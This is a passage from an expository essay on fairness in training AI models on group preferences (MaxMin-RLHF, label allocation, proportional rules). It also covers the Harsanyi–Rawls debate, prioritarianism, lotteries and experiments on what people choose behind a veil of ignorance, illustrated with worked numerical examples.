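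The reason is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. Error again shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a group with 2% of the comparisons has about 3.2 times the error of one with 20%. The training raises the lowest estimated reward, but a small group's estimate may barely reflect what its members want.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a reward model that uses data from all groups to learn how to describe each answer by a few shared traits, such as clarity or politeness. The model then learns only how much weight each group gives to each trait. With five traits, a small group's data have to determine five weights instead of perhaps a thousand parameters. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF, and its advantage was clearest when the minority was small.

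The repair works to the extent that groups share traits. If a minority cares about something no one else does, the data on it still has to come from that minority, as with the pooled estimates for small groups of patients. The method also assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group, or has inferred it as MaxMin-RLHF does.

### Deciding whose preferences to collect

A developer can also help badly represented people by asking them more questions. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have an AI system predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and pay for human labels on only some comparisons. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat those human labels as a resource to allocate. A person's welfare here is the accuracy of the data about them, measured as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels.

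Suppose there are two groups of one person each, with ten comparisons per person and a budget of ten human labels. The AI's squared error is 0.3 on each of the first person's comparisons and 0.2 on each of the second's, so their accuracies start at 0.7 and 0.8. Each human label raises the first person's accuracy by 0.03 or the second's by 0.02.

| Labels for each person | First person | Second person | Mean |
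|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.850 |

Giving every label to the first person produces the highest mean. If the developer also sets floors of 0.8 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, an equal split has the highest mean of the allocations that meet both. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the plain mean can miss floors the budget could have met, and can leave a group far below its floor. They also prove that if all the floors can be met together, some set of group weights exists for which at least one allocation with the highest weighted mean meets them all.

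The words "at least one" matter because the right weights can also allow splits that break a floor. In the example, the right weight for the second person is 1.5 times the first person's. A label is then worth the same to either person, so all the splits tie. If the second person's weight is any higher, every label goes to them and the first person stays at 0.7. A developer may therefore need the floors as well as the weights to pick the right split.

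In their experiments, Ding and colleagues replaced the floors with the alpha-fairness formula and extra weight for a target group, a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated users. The results below are for one collection of users, with human labels for 20% of comparisons.

| Labelling policy | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
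| Highest mean | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| α = 6, double weight for the target group | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

*Accuracy of the training data, in per cent.*

Maximising the mean already helped the worst-served tenth by more than 10 points. A label helps most where the AI's prediction is furthest from the truth, and people with many such predictions are also the worst served, so those who most need labels are largely those who gain most from them. Raising α from 0 to 6 without a target group improved the result for the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points. Giving priority to the target group slightly reduced accuracy for the worst-served tenth in this collection, because the target group's members were not chosen for being badly served.

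Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the data. In the two collections where they compared four welfare settings, the choice of setting changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. Picking comparisons with their method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. For this kind of data, finding the comparisons that the AI gets wrong seems to matter more than the exact degree of inequality aversion.

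### The case for averages and for proportional shares

The preferences of different groups conflict in training only if one model has to give everyone the same answers. A developer could instead adapt the model to each user, giving short answers to people who like them, just as a hospital can set separate cut-offs for two groups. Adapting the model does not resolve the conflict when an answer affects other people, such as advice on who should get a kidney.

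Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority. The majority's favourite answer is worth 10 to each person in the majority and nothing to anyone in the minority, while the minority's favourite is worth 10 to each person in the minority and nothing to anyone in the majority.

| Rule | Share of answers the majority likes | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
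|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Proportional | 80% | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Highest minimum | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin gives no weight to group size. If the minority were only 2% of the population, it would still get half the answers, and average welfare would be 5 instead of 9.8. The result also depends heavily on the number of groups, because splitting off another small cluster with different tastes could give it as much influence as any other group. Maximizing average welfare avoids both problems by counting each person equally, but it leaves the minority with nothing.

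Defenders of proportional shares want each group's influence to match its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, RLHF without a penalty always gives the first. A shift of 2 points in opinion, or a few dishonest annotators, would reverse every answer. But under a proportional rule, a group can gain only limited influence by misreporting its preferences.

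Their method does not require data on who belongs to which group. It uses the comparisons to work out which group sizes are possible. For example, if an answer beats one rival in 60% of comparisons and another in 45%, at most 45% of people can have it as their first choice. The method then gives each answer a probability of at least a certain fraction of the share of people who like it best. It cannot guarantee exact proportionality, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

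Proportional rules can rule out a good compromise. Suppose a third answer were worth 9 to everyone in the example. It would give both the highest average and the highest minimum, but a strictly proportional rule would never select it, because it is nobody's first choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition uses only first choices.

A different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains a model whose answers do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival model. According to Halpern and colleagues, when each annotator supplies one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare, while standard reward learning can lose at least about twice as much. When there are only two answers, Nash learning also always chooses the one the majority prefers, however slim that majority is, so it does not address the complaint about proportionality.

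Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare subject to a floor for each person or group. This again gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach gives maximin. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than if the model chose between answers at random.

They applied this to the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model answers. Some annotators fell below zero under the average-welfare rule, under RLHF and under a rule that follows randomly chosen annotators. Floors removed the harm below the chosen level, and average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

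## The moral arguments and what people choose in experiments

How much average welfare an institution should give up for its worst-off members is a moral question. Two of the best-known answers come from the same thought experiment. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose for their society if they did not know which position in it they would hold. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise average welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would first make the worst position as good as possible.

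Suppose a health service has 1,000 patients and can afford only one of two treatments. The first would bring a large benefit to 900 people with a mild condition, and the second would bring a small benefit to 100 people with a severe condition.

| | 900 mild patients | 100 severe patients | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 60 | 30 | 57 |
| Treat the mild condition | 70 | 30 | 66 |
| Treat the severe condition | 60 | 35 | 57.5 |

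### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that people make a moral rather than a selfish judgement when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person facing known chances maximises expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for someone. With n people, each person's utility counts for 1/n, so expected utility equals average utility. In the example, the chooser has a 90% chance of being a mild patient and a 10% chance of being a severe one. Treating the mild condition gives an expected utility of 66 and treating the severe one gives 57.5, so the chooser treats the mild condition.

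Harsanyi first published this argument in 1953. In 1955 he added another, which needs no imaginary chooser. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain it with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The 1955 argument assumes that expected utility theory applies to moral judgements as well as to each person's interests, and that if each person's prospects are equally good under two plans, the plans are equally good overall.

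Suppose Ann and Bob both need treatment. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides whether both get it or neither does. Under the second, the toss decides which one of them gets it. Each has an even chance under either plan, so the plans are equally good for Ann, equally good for Bob and therefore equally good overall. By expected utility theory, the value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes, which means that

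value(both) + value(neither) = value(Ann only) + value(Bob only)

If treating neither has a value of zero, the value of treating both is the value of treating only Ann plus the value of treating only Bob, with no bonus for equality.

A defender of maximin can deny that the plans are equally good. Ann and Bob always end up equal under the first plan, while one of them always misses out under the second. If welfare is 40 without treatment and 60 with it, the expected minimum is 50 under the first plan and 40 under the second. The two sides disagree about whether this difference can matter when each person's prospects are the same under both plans.

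Harsanyi's arguments concern average utility, which may not be the quantity that an agency averages. Suppose an agency can raise one person's income from $20,000 to $25,000 or another's from $60,000 to $70,000. Average income rises more if the agency helps the richer person. But if utility is the logarithm of income, as it is for some people who dislike risk, average utility rises more if the agency helps the poorer person, who would gain 0.22 compared with 0.15 for the richer one. An agency that maximises average income or average years of life can't appeal to Harsanyi's arguments unless people value each extra dollar or year equally.

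Rawls objected that such utilities measure people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people gamble at bad odds because they want the prize so much. On his view, someone who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. That may be true of some gamblers, but others may enjoy risk or misjudge the odds, so an agency could not measure their welfare from their bets alone.

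### Securing the worst position

Rawls calls the imaginary choice the *original position* and places the choosers behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their talents, wealth and place in society. Unlike Harsanyi, he gives them no probabilities, so they should apply maximin to their own prospects. In the example, they would treat the severe condition because the worst outcome would be 35, compared with 30 if the service treated the mild one.

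The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions that, for Rawls, make maximin a rational rule:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The worst outcome of the maximin choice is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role. The other two hold in the example only if life at 35 is acceptable and life at 30 is not. If life at 35 is also unacceptable, neither treatment guarantees an acceptable life. If life at 30 is acceptable, the chooser has little reason to give up the 10 points that most patients could gain. If the lowest acceptable level lies between 30 and 35, a floor at that level would protect the severe patients just as well as maximin.

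The encyclopedia similarly says that Rawls uses the argument to support equal basic liberties and a guaranteed social minimum, but that the *difference principle*, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, needs other arguments. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the first without relying on the second.

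Another argument is based on reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls compares each arrangement with an equal division, not with what people have now. Suppose an equal division would give everyone 50. One alternative gives the better-off 90 and the worse-off 55, and another gives them 70 and 60. Both groups gain from either alternative, but the difference principle selects the second, because under the first the better-off get their last 20 points at the expense of the worse-off.

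Another argument concerns stability. A society lasts only if its members willingly support its rules, and Rawls thought it too much to expect this support from people whose prospects had been sacrificed for the gains of others. This claim is partly empirical, and Harsanyi doubted the psychology behind it. He wrote that a society in which a sense of justice always came before self-interest would be unlike any that historians know.

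Philosophers still disagree about what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose. Gustafsson argues that they would reject the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that this argument assumes what utilitarians need to prove, namely that what is rational for one person is rational for a group.

### Harsanyi's objections

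Harsanyi thought that nobody could avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first implies that you think the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, even if you have never thought of a number. Similarly, a gain of 5 outweighs a gain of 10 only if it is more than twice as likely, so anyone who chooses the severe treatment to maximise their own expected welfare must act as if their chance of being a severe patient were more than two-thirds, when it is actually one in ten.

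Maximin leads to absurd choices in everyday life. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin favours the dull job, however small the risk, and the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. The encyclopedia defends using it in the original position because the choice made there is final and affects every later choice, whereas most decisions leave people a chance to recover their losses. People who buy health insurance may not be unusually timid, but have something they cannot bear to lose. This is a good reason to protect essentials, but a weak one for giving up any amount of comfort to make the worst-off group very slightly better off.

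Harsanyi's best-known example concerns two patients with pneumonia and one dose of an antibiotic. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the patient with cancer, the less fortunate of the two.

This depends on judging people by their condition before treatment. Suppose both patients would die now without the drug, and it would give the first 40 years and the second six months. In years left to live, the outcomes are (40, 0) if the first patient gets the drug and (0, 0.5) if the second does. The minimum is zero either way, so leximin breaks the tie in favor of the first patient, who would recover.

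A second example is harder to answer. Spare resources could pay for advanced mathematics teaching for a gifted student or for training that would give a person with a severe intellectual disability some minor satisfaction. The disabled person is worse off whichever option society chooses, so maximin favors the training, however small the gain. In an extreme case, maximin would require raising one person's welfare from 30 to 30.1 even if this lowered the welfare of 999 others from 70 to 31, and average welfare would fall from about 70 to about 31.

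### What Rawls's reply means for a single hospital

Rawls replied in 1974 that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", so it does not tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He argued that the example of two patients could be scaled up to a national policy on whether to treat the several hundred thousand people who would benefit most before the most hopelessly ill. He also asked what number of people could separate small cases from large ones.

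Harsanyi is right that the number of people affected can't explain the difference by itself, but Rawls's distinction is more plausible if it is between kinds of institution. The difference principle applies to the *basic structure* of a society, which Prindle Institute (2026) lists as its constitution, judiciary, forms of property, economy and family. These institutions shape people's whole lives, and few people can opt out of them. So the tax law of a tiny country is part of the basic structure, while a hospital chain with a million patients may fall outside it.

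If, as this reply holds, the difference principle does not apply to a single hospital, then the antibiotic example is not a counterexample to it. But a developer also cannot cite Rawls as the authority for building the worst-group objective into the hospital's software. The developer would need another justification, such as the hospital's purpose or the law. It also does not follow from the reply that the hospital should maximise average welfare.

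Applying the principle separately in each institution can also defeat its purpose, a problem Franke (2024) raised for algorithms in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. A response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also holds that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

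Suppose a housing office can give Ana 2 points of welfare and Ben 5, or give each 3. A health office can give Ana 5 and Ben 2, or give each 3. If each office maximises the smaller amount it gives to either person, both choose the equal option, and Ana and Ben end up with 6 points each. If both offices had chosen the unequal option, Ana and Ben would have had 7 each.

A welfare office needs to know what other institutions do for the people it turns away. A benefit office that applies national law is closer to the basic structure than an office that runs a single training course, because its decisions help determine the lowest income anyone has to live on.

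A transplant service is harder to classify. It is one institution among many, but its decision is as final for the patient as any in the original position, and no other agency can compensate a patient who doesn't get a liver. Yet Rawls's second condition isn't met, because when there are too few livers, no allocation can guarantee everyone an acceptable outcome.

*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, not to the single worst-off person, although most writers interpret it as leximin. The worst-group objective is closer to this principle than maximin over persons, and it is less exposed to examples in which helping one person uses up everyone's resources. But Rawls meant the people with the poorest prospects in life, not the group for which a model makes the most errors.

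### Giving priority without limit or with one

In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit set out what he called the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. It does not give the worse-off absolute priority, so a large enough benefit to people who are better off can still outweigh a small one to people who are worse off. Its supporters are known as *prioritarians*.

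Parfit took an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a parent with a healthy child and a seriously ill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives Parfit's numbers. Moving to the city, near treatment for the ill child, would leave the healthy child with a welfare of 20 and the ill child with 10. Moving to the suburbs would leave them with 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 against 30, but the city is better for the ill child. A prioritarian chooses the city only if one extra point for the ill child matters more than five extra points for the healthy child.

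A prioritarian adds up g(u) over everyone, where g rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. Alpha fairness is one such rule, and α sets how quickly g flattens. In Nagel's case, it favours the city once α reaches about 1.9. In the health-service example, each treatment raises its patients' welfare by a sixth, so a severe patient's gain counts 2^(α−1) times as much as a mild patient's. The number of mild patients needed to outweigh the 100 severe ones therefore rises with α.

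| α | Treat the mild condition if the number of mild patients is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (average welfare) | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,600 |
| 11 | 102,400 |
| to infinity (maximin) | No number is enough |

With 900 mild patients, a prioritarian treats the mild condition if α is below about 4.2 and the severe condition if α is higher. Parfit does not say how much priority the worse-off should have, and thinks people must use their judgement. This makes the view flexible, but two prioritarians can disagree about a case as sharply as a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls.

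The Priority View gives priority to worse-off people because of how low their own welfare is, regardless of how much others have. Parfit compares welfare to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at 30 matters just as much whether everyone else is at 30 or at 90. The view therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, since making other people worse off does nothing for the person at 30. An egalitarian can often reach the same ranking by subtracting a suitable measure of inequality from total welfare, so an agency can adopt such a rule without deciding which justification is correct.

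To apply the view that worse-off people should get priority, we have to decide whether to measure how badly off people are at a given time or over their whole lives. Parfit asks whether to treat a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich or to pay for seaside holidays for the poor, when everyone involved would prefer a holiday to relief from the illness. The rich may be worse off during the illness but better off over their lives. Parfit's version of the view favours the poor, whereas giving priority to urgent needs would favour the sick.

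Risk creates another difficulty. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that leads to a welfare of 50 for certain, or one with an even chance of 20 or 85. The second has the higher expected welfare, 52.5, but if g is the square root, the certain option scores 7.07 and the risky one averages 6.85. A doctor who applied this rule would choose the certain option, even though the risky one gives the patient better prospects and nobody else is affected. Some prioritarians accept this and reject Harsanyi's assumption about prospects. Others apply g to each person's expected welfare, but this ignores how unequal the final outcomes will be.

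### Gains and losses that fall on different people

One objection to averaging is that it ignores the *separateness of persons*. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because they get both the pain and the benefit. But when the gain goes to someone else, it does not compensate the person who bears the loss. Rawls similarly denies in *A Theory of Justice* that a larger sum of advantages for many can justify sacrifices imposed on a few.

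In the health-service example, treating the mild condition produces 9,000 points of welfare, but no patient experiences more than 10 of them. A utilitarian treats the 9,000 points as one large benefit and weighs it against the 500 that the severe patients could gain. The objection also applies to prioritarians, who give extra weight to the severe patients' gains but still add up gains across people.

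Rawls made a related argument that denying resources to one person because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that using someone's body or property without their consent would fit that description, but denying them a resource they had no prior right to does not. He added that if it is wrong to put one person's great need before another's slight need, it must be even worse to do the opposite. In the example, a mild patient could ask why 5 points for someone else should come before 10 points for them.

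One way to respect the separateness of persons is to compare individuals instead of totals. The service finds the strongest complaint any one person could make about each option, then chooses the option where that complaint is weaker. A mild patient would lose 10 points from a starting level of 60, and a severe patient would lose 5 from 30. If α is used to weigh these complaints, the severe patient's is stronger whenever α is above 1. Under the prioritarian sum, α had to be above 4.2 to favor the severe patients.

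Comparing individuals' complaints one by one ignores how many people are on each side. That seems right when saving one person's life would mean a small inconvenience for millions of others. It is much less convincing when a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six would lose the same thing. Nobody has a stronger complaint than anyone else, so the method gives no reason to save the five unless ties go to the larger group.

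### Lotteries

When a rescuer can save either five people or one, some philosophers would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. This would save three people on average, two fewer than always rescuing the five. A lottery weighted by group size would save the five with a probability of five-sixths, and about 4.3 people on average. Those who reject both lotteries argue that each of the five has as much claim as the one, and that a coin toss gives four of those claims no weight.

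The case for a lottery is strongest when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Suppose two patients have the same need and would gain equally from the only available liver. The mean, the minimum and any prioritarian score are the same whoever gets it, so a doctor could give it to a friend without lowering any of them. But the other patient could reasonably complain about never having had a chance. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 against Harsanyi's view that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can be no better than either outcome.

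A utilitarian can still defend the lottery as protection against favouritism and bribery. Someone who agrees with Diamond would consider it fairer than an official's choice even if the official were perfectly honest. If a simpler method, such as taking patients in order of file number, is equally hard to manipulate, the utilitarian has reason to prefer it, but Diamond's supporter would still favour the lottery, because anyone who knew the file numbers in advance could see that one patient never had a chance.

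In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) distinguishes between treating people equally beforehand, by giving them the same chances, and afterwards, by giving them the same result. Democracies usually require the second. People with the same income and deductions pay the same tax, and nobody would accept a lottery to decide who paid. But the United States has chosen people at random for jury service, tax audits, immigration visas and military service in Vietnam. Doctors also assign patients to treatments at random in clinical trials, although medical ethics permits this only when the doctors do not know which treatment is better.

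An even lottery lowers the expected benefit when claims are unequal. If a liver would give one patient 10 more years and another only 1, the lottery produces 5.5 years on average, compared with 10 if the first patient gets the liver. In the health-service example, claims are equal at α = 1, where a mild patient's gain counts as much as a severe patient's. Giving every patient the same chance would then mean tossing a coin between the treatments, and the expected mean would be 61.75, compared with 66 if the service treated the mild condition for certain.

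Claims are rarely exactly equal, but an agency often can't tell which is stronger. If two patients are predicted to gain 700 and 710 days, and the predictions are typically off by 200, their ranking is close to chance. A lottery among people whose scores are too close to distinguish would lose little expected welfare. It would also avoid presenting an arbitrary result as a medical judgement, and the agency could use the results to learn how much the treatment helps.

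### Choosing principles behind a veil

In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began testing what people would choose in something like the original position. Groups of five students learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a floor, or maximise the average within a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each member to an income class, in a distribution that fitted the group's principle, and paid them accordingly.

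*Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 1992 book, reports experiments in which about 78% of groups chose to maximise average income with a floor under the lowest income. About 12% chose to maximise the average alone, and 9% chose to maximise it with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Only about 1% chose to maximise the lowest income, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle.

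The result counts against the claim that people behind a veil would obviously choose maximin or obviously choose the average. But it leaves open the level of the floor, which can change the decision. In the health-service example, a group with a floor of 30 treats the mild condition, while one with a floor of 35 treats the severe one. The students also knew that chance would determine their place, which is closer to Harsanyi's version of the choice than to Rawls's, and they stood to lose a modest payment rather than their prospects in life.

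*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested the idea on an AI assistant. In one version, group members gathered wood from fields, some with many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help where it would add most to the group's total or help the worst-off members. Only some participants knew how good their own field was.

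Participants who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference. Those who chose without knowing their position mentioned fairness more often in their reasons, and they were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This supports Rawls's idea that people can keep a commitment made behind the veil of ignorance, at least for the length of an experiment.

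The two sets of experiments are less contradictory than they look. Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice between two principles, neither of which was the average with a floor, and some of the people who chose to help the worst-off might have preferred that compromise. Their main comparison was between people who knew their position and people who did not. It shows that the veil moved choices towards the worst-off, but it doesn't show that most people would accept a loss of any size on their behalf.

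In other situations the veil moves people towards the average. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some first considered what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone affected by a decision. Across several kinds of dilemma, they made more utilitarian choices than people who had not done this exercise. In one dilemma, a hospital could take oxygen from one patient to save nine others. At least one patient dies either way, so saving more lives does not lower the minimum. The veil may make people consider everyone affected, but what they then choose depends on the options.

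### Surveys on health care

Health care surveys find support for aims that neither average welfare nor the minimum captures. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*, asked people to choose between a cheap cancer-screening test that would cover everyone and save 1,000 lives and a better one that would cover only half the population but save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheaper test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision-making.

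If a lottery decides which half gets the better test, everyone has a higher chance of survival before the draw than if all get the same test. Many respondents were still willing to give up 100 lives so that everyone would get the same test, rather than an equal chance at the better one. A utilitarian would call this a mistake, and many of the respondents might agree if someone described the 100 people who would die.

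Another approach is to estimate inequality aversion directly. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, asked members of the public to choose between programmes that would benefit the richest and poorest fifths of the population by different amounts. The median answer corresponded to an α of about 11. At current levels of health, this means a gain for the poorest fifth counts six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

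It would be wrong to apply the English respondents' α of 11 to the example, where it would mean treating the severe condition unless there were more than 102,400 mild patients. The respondents were comparing lifetimes of many healthy years, and α depends on where a scale has its zero. The weight of six or seven is easier to interpret than α, but it also applies only to gaps of roughly the size in the survey.

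People also care about facts that the formulas omit. In the kidney study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, for example, they cared about the patients' past behaviour. A survey that leaves out such facts will make people's views look closer to one of the standard rules than they are.

### From what people choose to what is right

A majority can be wrong about fairness, so an experiment alone cannot show which rule is correct. If 78% of groups choose a floor, that does not mean the other 22% have made a moral mistake. Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they were fully rational and unbiased. An experiment can keep participants from knowing their position in a game, but not their upbringing, class or nationality.

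Experiments can still test factual claims that the moral arguments depend on. Rawls's argument from stability is weaker if people at the bottom would willingly support a rule that maximises the average. Harsanyi appeals to common sense as well as theorems, so it matters whether people outside philosophy share the reactions his examples rely on. Experiments can also reveal an option that theorists have neglected, as they did when the floor proved popular.

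Asking people directly whether they value equality is more reliable than inferring it from their everyday behaviour. Manski proves that, under certain conditions, people who care about equality make the same private choices as people who do not. A commuter who wants a more equal society still picks the best route to work, because one person's route has no effect on equality. But the same commuter might vote for a policy that made their own journey longer. An agency that infers people's values from what they buy or which jobs they take would miss their concern for equality.

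Manski thinks people's views about distribution belong in the measure of social welfare. He quotes a 2025 review by the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who argue that it makes little sense to design policies as if people cared only about their own consumption when many also care about inequality. On this view, surveys can be used both to test the moral arguments and to help define what the government should maximise. But the same method would also count the wishes of people who want more inequality or favour discrimination against some group, and excluding those wishes requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from surveys.
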